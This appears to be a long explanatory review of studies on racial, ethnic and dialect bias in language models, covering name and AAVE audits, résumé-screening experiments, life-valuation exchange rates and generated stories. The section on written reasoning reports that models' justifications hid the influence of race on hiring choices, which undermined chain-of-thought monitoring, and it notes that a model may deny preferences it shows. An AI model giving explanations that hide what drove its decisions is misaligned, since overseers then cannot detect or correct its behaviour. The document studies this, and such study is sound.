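Other results do not fit the stereotypes. Models called people with Arab names angry less often than people with White names, and they called people with Asian names self-disciplined less often. With 39 descriptions for each group, some will match a stereotype by chance, so the results that don't fit deserve equal attention.

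All four minority groups scored lower than the White group on "self-disciplined", by 2.6 to 6.0 points. Every comparison used the same 40 White names, so if those names happen to suggest unusually disciplined people, all four gaps would appear together. Young and Matthews had this problem when a single name, Greg Baker, created an apparent difference in pain ratings. Comparing the minority groups with each other avoids the problem, and Black names still scored about three points below Asian names.

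### How many of the gaps could be chance

Törnberg ran 2,964 tests, one for every combination of 19 models, 39 descriptions and four minority groups. At the usual 5% threshold, about 148 would look significant even if no model responded to a name. He therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

The procedure starts from each test's p-value, which is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the name made no difference. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank *k* at which

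p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k / 2,964) × 0.05

Every result up to that rank counts as significant. Here, 116 results passed, each with a p-value below about 0.002. Around six of them may still be false alarms.

The 116 results are only 3.9% of the tests, and most are scattered. Of the 156 combinations of group and description, seven reached significance in three or more models. "Hireable" for Arab names did so in the most models, 12, followed by "self-disciplined" for Black names, with seven. The 19 models split almost evenly on the direction of the gap for two of the other five combinations, "creative" for Black names and "creative" for Arab names.

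A phrase such as "18 of 19 models" means that 18 models had gaps in the same direction, including any gaps too small to distinguish from zero. All 19 of the "hireable" gaps for Black names were that small.

If the 19 models were independent and each equally likely to lean either way, at least 18 would lean the same way less than once in 10,000 tries. But they may not be independent, because eight come from OpenAI and all 19 were given the same names in the same sentences. Their agreement on direction still suggests that they share a response to these names, which could reflect the names' associations with age or class as well as ethnicity.

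Gaps of one or two points rarely affect a particular person, but they can distort research. Suppose a sociologist wants to compare how often Black and White users write aggressive posts, and the true rate is 20% in both groups. If a model with the 1.2-point gap from the table labels 20,000 posts from each group, the sociologist will find rates of 21.2% and 20%. A difference that large would arise by chance only about three times in a thousand, so the sociologist would probably publish it as real. Checking a few hundred labels by hand would not reveal the error, because it affects only about one post in a hundred. Törnberg warns that the usual check, which compares a small sample of the model's labels with human labels, is unlikely to reveal such errors.

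### Dialect has much larger effects

For the second experiment, Törnberg took 15 introductions in Standard American English and rewrote them in AAVE, using nine grammatical features. These include "be" for habitual actions ("he be working"), a dropped "is", double negatives and "ain't". He did the same with 20 messages in which someone expresses frustration or confronts another person. The models answered up to 16 questions about these texts without being told anyone's race.

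The effects were far larger than those of names:

| Description | Gap for Black names, in percentage points | Gap for AAVE, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −0.9 | −77.4 |
| Educated speaker | −2.0 | −68.8 |
| Hireable | +3.1 | −30.5 |
| Self-disciplined | −6.0 | −14.8 |
| Poor | +0.5 | +7.8 |

The gap was significant in 121 of the 304 combinations of model and description (40%). The gaps for professional tone and educated speaker were significant in all 19 models, and the gap for hireable was significant in 14. Among the messages, AAVE raised the rate of "angry" labels by 15 points and "toxic" labels by 9.

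The size of the effect varied widely between models. For professional tone, the gap between standard and AAVE introductions ranged from 14.5 to 98.8 points. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was the most extreme overall. It judged 94% of the standard introductions professional in tone and none of the AAVE ones. It linked the writer to drug use for less than 1% of the standard introductions and 27% of the AAVE ones, and to prison for 0% and 22%.

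The experiment used few texts, all written for the purpose, and real speakers may use the nine features less densely. The models also received the texts in mixed batches of ten, so an AAVE introduction often appeared beside standard ones, which may have made the contrast sharper than if each text had been rated alone. These weaknesses make the exact size of the effects uncertain, but they could hardly explain a drop of 77 points in tone or 30 points in hireability.

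### Is it prejudice, or a judgment about tone?

Some of these gaps could arise because the AAVE texts are informal. A model that calls one unprofessional might be describing its register, the level of formality that a writer chooses. Törnberg replies that AAVE follows consistent rules, so there is no linguistic basis for rating it as less professional or less educated. That is true of the grammar, but "professional" refers to a social convention, which in American offices favours Standard English. A model that describes this convention accurately could still put AAVE speakers at a disadvantage.

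The objection that register explains the results is strongest for professional tone, where the numbers are largest, because tone is a property of the text. It is weaker for hireability and intelligence, which are properties of the person, and it fails for drug use and prison, because informal grammar is not evidence of either. Register might therefore explain much of the 77-point gap, but it cannot explain all of Llama 4 Maverick's results.

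Törnberg did not include a control text that was equally informal but had no association with Black speakers, such as casual Standard English full of slang. If such text also lowered hireability by 30 points, race would have little to do with the gap.

Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University gave ten open-weight models the same sentences in Standard American English, AAVE, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, according to an interview with them reported in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models* (Smith, 2026). Nigerian Standard English is a formal variety, but its speakers are mostly Black. If models judge it about as harshly as AAVE, the speaker's perceived race is the more likely cause. If they judge it like Standard American English, the more likely cause is the variety's prestige.

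Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes a study that adapted the matched guise technique, a 1960s method in which people rate recordings of one speaker using different accents. The researchers wrote 260 groups of sentences with the same meaning and had the models consider each speaker as a tenant, a neighbour and a roommate. They measured how much probability each model gave to adjectives such as "reliable" and "shady", which produced more than half a million scores. The models associated different dialects with different stereotypes.

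They chose housing because landlords have a record of judging callers by their speech. In US telephone experiments from the late 1990s onwards, callers who sounded Black got fewer viewings and less information, often before anyone asked about their income.

Abdullah argues that ordinary tests would miss this bias because it appears in the model's probabilities, not in the text it writes. Measuring probabilities makes the method sensitive but limits what the scores can show about decisions, because a model may give "shady" a slightly higher probability for one dialect and still recommend the same tenant. Orji's argument that any difference must come from the dialect is sound, but a dialect includes its level of formality, so matching the texts' meaning does not rule out an effect of register.

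News broadcasts are a cleaner test because they are formal in any variety of English. In *Cultural Identity and Technological Representation in Nigerian News Casting*, Agbeleoba asked GPT-4 to rate the professionalism of four broadcast texts from 1 to 10, each in a Standard English and a Nigerian English version. GPT-4 rated the Nigerian versions significantly lower and described local features as "informalities" or "errors". This suggests that differences in formality don't fully explain the lower ratings. However, the study used only four texts, and GPT-4 is several generations old.

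Researchers can also keep tone from affecting the result by naming a dialect instead of using it. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) tried both for varieties such as Bavarian. According to AIhub, ten models judged the same content in Standard German and in seven regional varieties. Every model associated dialect speakers with negative adjectives and showed the same bias in its decisions. Telling a model that a person speaks a dialect increased the bias more than showing it text in the dialect. A label does not make a text any less formal, so at least part of the bias must concern the speakers themselves.

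### Why names and dialect pull in opposite directions

Törnberg's explanation, that developers have corrected for names but not for dialect because auditors notice names more readily, fits the contrast between Black names and AAVE. It fits the other groups less well, because it predicts the largest bonus for the groups that auditors test most. American audits routinely include Hispanic names, yet the average hireability gap for these names was −0.1 points and only seven of the 19 models favoured them. Arab names had by far the largest bonus, although they are less common in such audits (Gaebler and colleagues, for example, did not use them). Developers may have corrected for ethnicity in general, with uneven results, but that explanation is less specific than Törnberg's.

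The German results also seem to conflict with it, because explicit labels produced more bias even though they are the easiest cue to notice. The conflict is weaker than it looks, since auditors probably pay little attention to prejudice against Bavarians and developers would therefore have had no reason to correct it in either form.

Post-training may also add to the dialect penalty. Developers often use a reward model, which scores possible answers in place of a human judge, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. *Rejected Dialects* compares reward models' scores for the same texts in African American English and White mainstream English. The scores matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on average for the African American English texts, and the White mainstream version often scored higher. Replies in mainstream English also scored higher when the user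 had written in African American English. A language model trained with such scores could learn to rate African American English lower than it did before.

Researchers could test both ideas by running the two experiments on a single open-weight model before and after post-training. If Törnberg is right, the bonus for minority names should appear only after post-training, and the dialect penalty should stay about the same. If reward models are the cause, the dialect penalty should grow. A stronger test would be to train one copy of the model to ignore names in hiring and another to ignore dialect, then check whether each copy also becomes less sensitive to the other cue.

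### Labels that can be right or wrong

Questions about tone or character leave a model a lot of freedom in how it answers. Dialect seems to matter less when the text itself contains the answer, as in stance detection, where a model decides whether a post supports or opposes someone.

Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025), in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs’ Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, used real tweets about Joe Biden, Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders. A separate program estimated each tweet's dialect and labelled only 339 of about 20,900 as African American Vernacular English (AAVE). They compared these with 339 tweets in Standard American English, with the same share of supportive tweets in each group. They tested GPT-3.5 and four smaller open models, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. All five are much less capable than today's chatbots.

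The main measure compares how often a model correctly recognises a stance in each dialect. A value of 0 means the rates are equal, and 1 or −1 means the model always recognises the stance in one dialect and never in the other. The difference, regardless of direction, averaged 0.04 for GPT-3.5 and between 0.07 and 0.09 for the other models.

Even these modest figures probably overstate the effect. With three politicians and two stances, a typical comparison involves about 57 AAVE tweets. A model that is right 80% of the time would show average differences of roughly 0.04 to 0.06 by chance, because random errors in opposite directions don't cancel out when the differences are averaged as absolute values. The paper's abstract describes significant stereotypes, including a link between AAVE and opposition to Trump. In the results section, Dubreuil and colleagues are more cautious and report "very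 little bias" by dialect. Only one model, FLAN, showed the link to Trump.

In four of the five models, the complexity of the writing had a larger effect than dialect. In a set of debate posts, for example, most models were more likely to label a post as opposing marijuana if it was hard to read. Style can therefore change a label even when it has no obvious connection to race, which gives some support to the register objection.

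*DIA-HARM* (2026) covers far more dialects. It tests 16 disinformation detectors on 195,000 texts in 50 varieties of English. Dialect lowered the detectors' F1 scores by 1.4% to 3.6% on human-written texts and made almost no difference on AI-generated texts. A few models lost more than 33% on a mixture of the two. Most of the dialect versions came from a program that applies grammatical rules, so the results may not hold for text written by speakers of those dialects.

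### Accents in spoken requests

Some newer models take in audio directly, so a speaker's accent can influence them even when the words are identical. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) tests three such models with six accents and has a judge, usually another language model, compare the models' replies. Replies to Eastern European accents won only 31.6% of their comparisons and did worse than replies to every other accent. The gap varied by model: LFM2-Audio's average helpfulness score was 0.59 points higher for Southern British, its best accent, than for Eastern European, while Qwen3-Omni's spread across accents was 0.14 points.

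The judge found no difference in respectfulness in 88% of comparisons, so the models were about equally polite to everyone. When it picked the best and worst replies from a group, the evidence of unequal treatment mostly disappeared. The six accents had estimated quality shares between 0.151 and 0.184, compared with about 0.167 each if treatment were equal. None differed significantly from mainstream American English.

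Multiple-choice questions limit such differences. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) reports that speech models' answers depended relatively little on who was speaking and more on the language used and the order of the options. The pattern held when the researchers cloned the voices of three real speakers with American, British and Indian accents. Changing the speed of the recordings affected the answers noticeably more than changing the volume.

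Volume matters more when the model's task is to judge the speech itself. Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) found in *Louder, Longer, Livelier* that six models used as judges consistently rated louder recordings higher. A researcher who compares accents without matching the volume could therefore mistake the effect of loudness for prejudice. Asking the model for its reasons would probably not expose the mistake, because the judges' explanations rarely mentioned the feature of the sound that had changed the score. Törnberg similarly points out that when models justify a label for written text, they seldom mention the influence of a name or dialect.

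## What happens when models choose between people?

Ratings often lead to a decision about someone, and many people now ask a model to make the decision itself. *What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2025; first posted in 2024) was an early audit of such requests. The researchers wrote 42 prompts that named a person and asked for a number, such as what to offer them for a used bicycle, what salary to propose to them as a new lawyer, or how likely they were to win an election or a chess match. They ran each prompt 100 times with each of 40 names and collected 168,000 answers from a late-2023 version of GPT-4.

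GPT-4 suggested much lower opening offers for a bicycle or a car when the seller's name was common among Black Americans than when it was common among White Americans. Women's names also led to worse outcomes than men's, and the names of Black women led to the worst. The only consistent exception was basketball, where the model predicted that teams would pick Black players earlier. Five other models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, gave similar results.

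The gaps depended on what else the prompt contained. Each prompt came in three versions: one without details, one with a description, and one that added a relevant number, such as the bicycle's resale value of $500. The number removed the gap in most scenarios. A description alone had mixed effects, and for a house in Austin it created a racial gap. Some of GPT-4's answers included the assumption that the White seller lived in a neighbourhood with higher prices per square foot. This suggests that the model inferred missing information from the name, and stopped doing so when the prompt supplied a figure.

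The audit used the surname Washington for all the Black names and Becker for all the White ones, so anything peculiar to either surname would affect the whole comparison. Surnames could not explain why Black women did worse than Black men, though, because both groups had the same one.

In contrast to these results, Gaebler and colleagues found that language models rated minority teaching applicants slightly higher than White ones. Other early work on hiring also disagreed with their finding. According to *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), Wilson and Caliskan found in 2024 that language models used to screen résumés reproduced many of the racial and gender disparities of older hiring software. Differences in models and tasks could explain some of this disagreement, but the wording around a résumé can also change a single model's results.

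### How company details change hiring decisions

In June 2025 Adam Karvonen, an independent researcher, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic published *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They took 111 real résumés from IT workers and added names and pronouns that signalled a Black or White man or woman. They then asked a model to say, yes or no, whether the employer should interview each candidate.

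Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination by race, gender or pregnancy is illegal. Another warned of legal trouble for discrimination either against or in favour of historically disadvantaged groups. A third told the model to look for hidden assumptions and to question any requirement that might exclude protected groups without good reason. The longest was several paragraphs long and argued that favouring people by race only replaces one bias with another.

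The gaps were close to zero with a simple prompt that gave no details about the employer. Karvonen and Marks then told the models that Meta was hiring for mid-level IT jobs and added text about its culture from the company's careers page. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose to interview Black candidates than White candidates with the same résumés, averaged over the four instructions. In the last column, the résumés had no names, and the candidate's college signalled their race.

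| Model | Simple prompt | With Meta's text | College cue, with Meta's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | +1.9 | +11.6 | +7.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | +10.3 | +7.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +1.1 | +8.9 | Not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.5 | +8.4 | Not reported |
| GPT-4o | +1.1 | +6.6 | Not reported |
| Gemma-3 27B | +0.5 | +3.8 | +2.6 |
| Gemma-2 27B | +0.4 | +2.1 | +2.3 |

All seven models favoured Black candidates once they had the company text. Women also had an advantage over men, though usually a smaller one. Mistral interviewed about 34% of White candidates and 46% of Black candidates. The ratio between these rates is 0.75, below the American regulators' threshold of 0.8.

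The instructions had unpredictable effects. The instruction banning discrimination in either direction cut Mistral's gap to 4 points, but Gemini 2.5 Flash had a gap of 11 points with that instruction and 6 with the short legal reminder. All the reported results come from prompts with one of the four instructions, so they do not show what the models would have done without any. The instructions could be contributing to the gaps by drawing attention to race.

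Part of the change may come from how selective the models became. With the simple prompt, Mistral approved 87% of candidates for interviews. Few were therefore close to rejection, and a slight preference could change few decisions. With Meta's text it approved only 40%, and the same preference could change many more. The two models with the smallest gaps still approved about 80% of candidates. But selectivity cannot explain the whole change. Claude Sonnet 4 approved 79% of candidates with one of the simple prompts, with a gap of less than half a point, and 82% with one of the Meta prompts, with a gap of 7.5 points.

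Karvonen and Marks also asked models to write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering. They report that this removed the gap under Meta's text, although in their detailed figures GPT-4o still favoured Black candidates by 3.8 points on average. They then added a rule that only candidates in roughly the top 10% should get an interview, and the average gap was 7.7 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 7.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 4.6 for GPT-4o. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude Sonnet 4, which rejected nearly everyone.) A gap of a few points matters more when the model accepts few people. With one of the instructions, GPT-4o interviewed Black candidates at twice the rate of White ones (12.6% compared with 6.3%).

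One possible cause was Meta's careers page, which says the company wants many different voices. The researchers deleted the whole section containing this language and retested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the gaps stayed about the same size. The models also favoured Black candidates when given text from Palantir for a job in Texas. The effect therefore does not depend on Meta's diversity language, but a model might still associate a famous technology company with diversity hiring from its name alone. Testing an invented company would help settle this.

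Hiding names would not have solved the problem either. To signal race on anonymous résumés, Karvonen and Marks added a line saying the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White university in the same city (Georgetown or Emory). For the two models with the largest gaps, this line had about two-thirds to three-quarters of the effect of a name and pronouns. The gap mostly disappeared when they neutralised the models' internal representation of race, which supports the view that race was the main cause, rather than the prestige or interests a college can also suggest.

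The prompts were still less realistic than a real vacancy because they lacked a detailed job description. According to Karvonen and Marks, a larger study by An and colleagues that did include job descriptions found gaps of only 1% to 2%. The models also date from 2024 and the first half of 2025. In 2026 results for newer models, Vohra and Ravikiran found no gap that survived statistical correction, while Törnberg found that models were slightly more likely to call people with Black names hireable. Neither experiment repeated the test with company text, so they cannot show whether that text still has this effect.

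### What the models write about their reasons

An employer might hope to catch unequal treatment by reading a model's explanations. AI companies hope to catch more dangerous behaviour in a similar way, through chain-of-thought monitoring. The model writes out its reasoning before it acts, and a person or another model checks the text for signs of such behaviour.

Karvonen and Marks tested whether reading a model's reasoning would reveal bias in hiring decisions. They looked only at conditions with a statistically significant gap by race or gender. They searched the reasoning of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o for words about race and gender, and also had GPT-4o review it. Neither method found any justification that mentioned race or gender.

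The next model tested was Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had trained to reason before answering. In a competitive version of the Meta test, with 20 interviews for more than 200 applicants, it chose to interview Black candidates more often than White candidates, and women more often than men, by 10 to 11 percentage points. For 63 résumés, the decision changed when the demographic cue changed. Race and gender did not appear as factors in the model's reasoning in any of these cases.

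One candidate had an electrical engineering degree, a military background and about 20 years in IT. When the candidate was named Tamika Williams, Claude wrote that her skills would transfer to a private company and recommended an interview. When the candidate was named Todd Baker, Claude listed nearly the same strengths but wrote that a lack of experience at modern technology companies might keep him out of the top tier. Neither explanation would look suspicious on its own.

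The cue may not have caused all 63 flips. The flips involve more than half of the résumés, while a gap of 10 or 11 points requires only about one decision in ten to change. Many of the others may be random, and nobody would expect the reasoning to mention race in those cases. But random flips would not consistently favour one group, so race or gender must have affected some of the decisions without appearing in the reasoning.

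Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning is more reliable when a task is too hard to solve without it. A model doing a ten-step calculation, for example, has to write the steps down. But a model can screen a résumé without writing any steps and then produce a plausible justification for its decision. To detect discrimination in easy decisions, an overseer therefore needs to compare outcomes across edited copies, because they will probably miss it if they only read the explanations.

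### Picking one of two candidates

A model that screens résumés can approve every applicant, but it has to choose between people when there is only one promotion or flat to give. Rozado (2026) tested 20 models on such choices in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, published the report that January.

Rozado used 24 scenarios. In half, the chosen person gained something, such as a university place, a mortgage or an organ transplant, and in the other half they lost something, for example through a layoff, an eviction or an arrest. Language models wrote 50 documents for each scenario, including application letters and medical reports. Two lines at the top of each document signalled the candidate's ethnicity, one with a typical name and the other with an explicit field such as "ethnicity: black". Each pair of documents appeared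 twice, with the candidates' ethnicities swapped the second time.

Most models showed no significant difference between ethnic groups. When Rozado pooled all 20, they chose White candidates slightly less often in the beneficial scenarios. The effect was only 0.035 on a scale from 0 (no relationship between ethnicity and the choice) to 1 (a perfect relationship). It disappeared when he removed the ethnicity field and kept the names. In the harmful scenarios, no model showed a significant difference.

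The order of the candidates had a clearer effect. In a similar experiment on gender, models picked the first candidate in 57% of the beneficial choices, and the pattern was similar for ethnicity. Rozado therefore recommends averaging a model's decisions over several orders. He also recommends hiding ethnicity and gender where possible, while still monitoring how each group fares.

Karvonen and Marks found large gaps using only names and pronouns, which seems to conflict with Rozado's results. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Rozado's candidates had different documents, and where one was clearly better, a slight ethnic preference could not have changed the choice. His prompts also contained no text about a real employer. And he pooled choices as varied as asylum claims, newspaper articles and promotions, which could hide a gap that exists only in hiring.

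Equal selection rates do not prove that a model makes good choices. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) warns that a résumé screener can appear neutral because it is bad at the task. A model that picked candidates at random, for example, would have no racial gap but would be useless to an employer.

Attempts to correct unfairness can also look more successful than they are. Companies often train hiring software on past decisions, and a common remedy for bias is to resample this data until every group has the same hiring rate. In *The Illusion of Fairness*, a 2026 AAAI conference paper, Sariola, Button and colleagues tested such remedies with data from a large correspondence experiment. In some cases the software seemed to treat groups equally by the usual measures, but a more appropriate measure showed a disparity of about 10%.

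When researchers treat employers' past decisions as the correct answers, a test will reward software for rejecting good applicants whom employers turned down because of their group. In a correspondence experiment, researchers assign characteristics to résumés at random, so they can estimate how much employers discriminated and correct for it. Sariola and colleagues found that such corrections could overcome the problem. They studied age discrimination and trained classifiers, so their result does not cover race or chatbots, but the same problem could affect any company that trains a language model on its own past hiring decisions.

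### How researchers calculate exchange rates between lives

Models can also choose between people in imaginary emergencies. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used such choices to estimate how much weight models give to people of different nationalities and religions. They expressed the results as exchange rates, where six to one means that the model treats six lives in one group as equal to one life in another.

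The researchers began with forced choices. They described two outcomes, such as saving 600 Christians from terminal illness or saving 500 Muslims, and asked the model which it would prefer. The model had to answer A or B. They presented each pair in both orders and counted how often the model picked each outcome.

From these counts they estimated a utility for each outcome, which is a number for how strongly the model favours it. Answers vary, so each outcome *x* has both an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The researchers chose the values that best predicted the model's answers with this formula:

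P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which converts the difference into a probability. It gives 50% when the two utilities are equal and about 82% when the expression in brackets is 0.9.

Next, they fitted a curve for each group to show how utility rises with the number of people saved, *N*:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

Because utility grows with the logarithm of the number of lives, going from 10 lives to 20 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 200. The researchers dropped any group whose utilities did not fit the curve well.

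Finally, they looked for the numbers of people in two groups, X and Y, that have the same utility. If both curves have the same slope *a*, setting them equal gives:

lives in Y per life in X = e^((b_X − b_Y) / a)

As an invented example, suppose that *a* is 0.5, that b_X is 0.9 higher than b_Y, and that the two variances add up to 1. When the groups are the same size, the model saves group X 82% of the time. The exchange rate is e^1.8, or about six lives in Y for one in X. If the difference between b_X and b_Y were only 0.17, the model would save group X 57% of the time and the exchange rate would be 1.4.

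The slope matters just as much. If the number of people had less effect on the model's choices, so that *a* was 0.25, the same 82% would produce an exchange rate of about 37 to one. A large ratio can therefore mean that a model strongly prefers one group, or that it has a moderate preference and the number of people has little effect on its choices.

### Results by country, religion and race

Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o treated one Japanese life as equal to about ten American lives. Of the 11 countries compared, Nigeria, Pakistan and India ranked highest and the United States lowest. They also estimated that the model treated one atheist life as equal to about ten Christian lives, and Muslims ranked highest among the religious groups. They note that its answers may deny any such preference when someone asks about it directly.

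Later in 2025, another writer applied a similar method to race in newer models. GPT-5 treated most groups almost equally but valued a White life at about a twentieth of any other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued a White life at an eighth of a Black life and an eighteenth of a South Asian one. Only Grok 4 Fast came close to valuing every group equally.

As in the hiring results, models favoured Black people over White people. The size of these ratios is much harder to interpret than their direction.

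### The dispute over the question

Critics argue that the forced choice is ambiguous because it doesn't specify what happens to the group the model doesn't pick. A model may treat it as a question about which piece of news is better. Suppose someone hears that a doctor has saved a patient from malaria. This is good news in Nigeria, where the disease is common, but in the United States, where it is rare, it might be a sign of an outbreak. A person could therefore prefer the Nigerian news without believing that a Nigerian life is worth more.

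One critic reran the experiment on GPT-4o with a clearer question that stated who would die under each option. For example, the model could save 600 Christians while 500 Muslims died, or save the 500 Muslims while the 600 Christians died. The table shows the estimated value of one life in each group under the two wordings.

| One life | Compared with | Original question | Clearer question |
|---|---|---|---|
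| Nigerian | One Japanese life | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| American | One Japanese life | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Muslim | One atheist life | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Christian | One atheist life | 0.17 | 0.73 |

With the paper's original wording, the model in the rerun valued one atheist life as much as 5.9 Christian lives, compared with roughly ten in the paper. With the changed wording, the number fell to 1.4. The model still valued atheist lives more, but the critic was not sure that the remaining gap was more than noise.

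The paper's first author replied that the team had chosen its wording deliberately, so that the model would judge the state of the world that each piece of news implies. If saving one group means the other dies, the question describes different states of the world, so the answers could reasonably differ. The team had also specified that the people "would otherwise die", to check that differences in health care between countries did not explain the results. This had not changed the ratios much.

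The author also reported that the ratios moved much closer to 1 when the model could reason before answering, and compared this to the difference between a person's quick reactions and considered judgments. This concession matters because a model making such decisions in practice would probably reason first. However, reasoning does not guarantee equal treatment. In Karvonen and Marks's experiments, it shrank the racial gap under Meta's text, but sizeable gaps returned once the employer became more selective.

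The reply supports the method but weakens the most alarming interpretation of the results. If the question measures reactions to news, a ratio of ten to one does not mean that GPT-4o values an atheist's life ten times as much as a Christian's. Yet the paper presents the ratios as the relative value of lives and calls them morally concerning.

*Utility Engineering* also reports that GPT-4o's utilities stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors or changed the phrasing. But they measured this stability with correlations, which show whether two sets of utilities follow the same pattern and ignore their scale. If every difference between groups shrank by 80%, the correlation would still be perfect, but the exchange rates would fall sharply. This result is therefore compatible with the critic's finding that wording changes the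 size of the ratios more than the order of the groups.

Choices about money can be just as sensitive to wording. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had models play simple games in which they divided a sum between players. Most models favoured equal splits, but their choices shifted when the researchers reframed the game, for example by hiding its social context.

The ratios are reasonable evidence that some models favour certain groups when they have to answer a short question immediately, but weak evidence of what a model would do if lives depended on it. The models only had to answer A or B to an obviously hypothetical question. A hospital's software would work from medical records and detailed rules, which could change its choices far more than the critic's small rewording changed the models' answers.

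The name of a group can also affect its ratio. In the later test of newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave "undocumented immigrants" the highest value of any category of immigrant or citizen, but ranked "illegal aliens" second from the bottom. The two terms describe largely the same people, so the difference must come mostly from the tone of the words. Wording might also lower the value of "white" lives, since Kohankhaki and colleagues suspect that models respond to the oddness of the word "white" in ordinary sentences. Researchers could test this by repeating the comparison with other descriptions of the same people, such as Americans of German descent.

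## How do stories, advice and code change with ethnicity?

Free text has no single outcome to compare, and stereotypes in it become visible only across many outputs. Researchers who study stories therefore count who appears, what role each character has, and what details the story adds about them.

Counting foreign characters in generated stories takes care, because many stories mention another country without including a character from it. *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities* (Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) looked for such characters in stories set in the United States. In one large group of stories, 11,620 mentioned another country only in connection with something like food, a language or a holiday, and 210 gave a character a foreign background. A simple word search also counts the name Michael Jordan as a mention of the country.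 When such a search linked a nationality to a story's secondary character, it was right 59% of the time, compared with 98% for a model that the researchers trained for the task.

### Who needs help in a story

Shieh, Vassel and colleagues had collected those stories for *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases in Narratives*, a version of which appeared in *Nature Communications* in January 2026. They asked five models from 2023 (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2) for very short stories about Americans at school, at work and in relationships. The prompts never mentioned race. Each of the 50 scenarios had a neutral version, such as a student who excels in science, and a version with unequal roles, such as a star student who mentors a struggling one. Each model wrote 1,000 stories per prompt, for a total of 500,000.

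The researchers inferred race from first names, using the probability that a real person with that name belongs to each group. Maria, for example, counted as 72% Hispanic. They then calculated two ratios:

representation ratio = a group's share of the characters / its share of the US population

subordination ratio = a group's share of the weaker roles / its share of the stronger roles

In the neutral stories, 71% to 84% of the characters were White, depending on the model and the setting. The typical representation ratio for White characters was between 1.25 and 1.34, while every minority group had a ratio below 1. Minority characters were more common in stories that included a character in a weaker role than in the neutral stories. The table shows how often some names appeared in the school stories.

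| Name | Neutral stories | Star student | Struggling student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 |
| John | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 |
| Maria | 550 | 364 | 13,580 |
| Juan | 8 | 12 | 2,213 |
| Jamal | 9 | 40 | 211 |
| Ahmed | 0 | 0 | 134 |
| Amari | 176 | 1,251 | 2 |

About 18% of the struggling students were named Maria. In one of Claude 2.0's stories, Maria has just moved from Mexico and needs John's help in Spanish class, although Spanish is her native language.

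Amari, a mostly Black name, is the main exception. Nearly all the star students called Amari came from PaLM 2, which used the name repeatedly. A model that answers the same prompt 1,000 times may repeat a few names, so half a million stories provide far less evidence than half a million independent ones would.

Shieh and colleagues report that Claude 2.0 was about 1,300 times more likely to cast Hispanic boys as struggling students than as stars. The direction of this pattern is much better established than its size, because ratios become this large when the number of stars is close to zero. Juan, for instance, is a star in only 12 stories, and 12 more would halve his ratio of 184.

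Nguyen and colleagues reused the stories to study nationality, which often signals ethnicity. Foreign characters had the weaker role 8,919 times and the stronger role 145 times, a ratio of 61.5. Characters from India and Pakistan were mostly new employees learning from an American software developer. Those from Guatemala, Haiti, Kenya and Nigeria were mostly patients of an American doctor, while French and German characters were more often friends. No character from an African country had the stronger role.

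Part of that ratio comes from the prompts, which gave the stronger role to an American by asking for "an American star student" or "an American doctor". To address this, the researchers generated 292,500 more stories with GPT-4.1 Nano, in which the stronger character came from each of 195 countries in turn. Only 172 stories contained a character from a different country, always in the weaker role. Of these, 21 were among the 1,500 stories about someone from the United States, a rate of 1.4%, compared with about 0.05% for the other stories. If the prompts alone were responsible, stories about other countries would have included foreign characters about as often as the American ones did. The evidence is limited, though, because it comes from 21 stories by one small model.

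Nguyen and colleagues also conclude that GPT-4.1 Nano behaves much like the older models, since the rates are close (1.4% and 1.8%). This comparison is faulty because the 1.8% is a share of all 500,000 older stories, half of which had neutral prompts, whereas every new prompt had unequal roles. Among the older stories with unequal roles, the rate is about 3.6%. It may therefore have fallen by more than half, although the wording of the prompts changed too.

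### What models add to a character

Much newer models still attach stereotyped details to characters. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 of them, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in ten languages. Most of the researchers work at Giskard, an AI security company. Each prompt specified one fact about the main character, such as religion or immigration status, and one of 36 situations, such as a job interview, and the model invented the rest. Three other language models then extracted the character's age, income, occupation and other attributes from each of about 650,000 stories.

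To find the associations, the researchers calculated a measure called lift:

lift = share of characters with detail *b* among those with attribute *a* / share with detail *b* among all characters

To take an invented example, if 4% of all characters work in finance but 12% of Jewish characters do, the lift is 3. The researchers kept the 1,580 associations that were statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2. They asked 247 people in Britain to rate, from 1 to 5, whether each association reinforces a harmful stereotype, and counted it as harmful if the median rating was at least 4.

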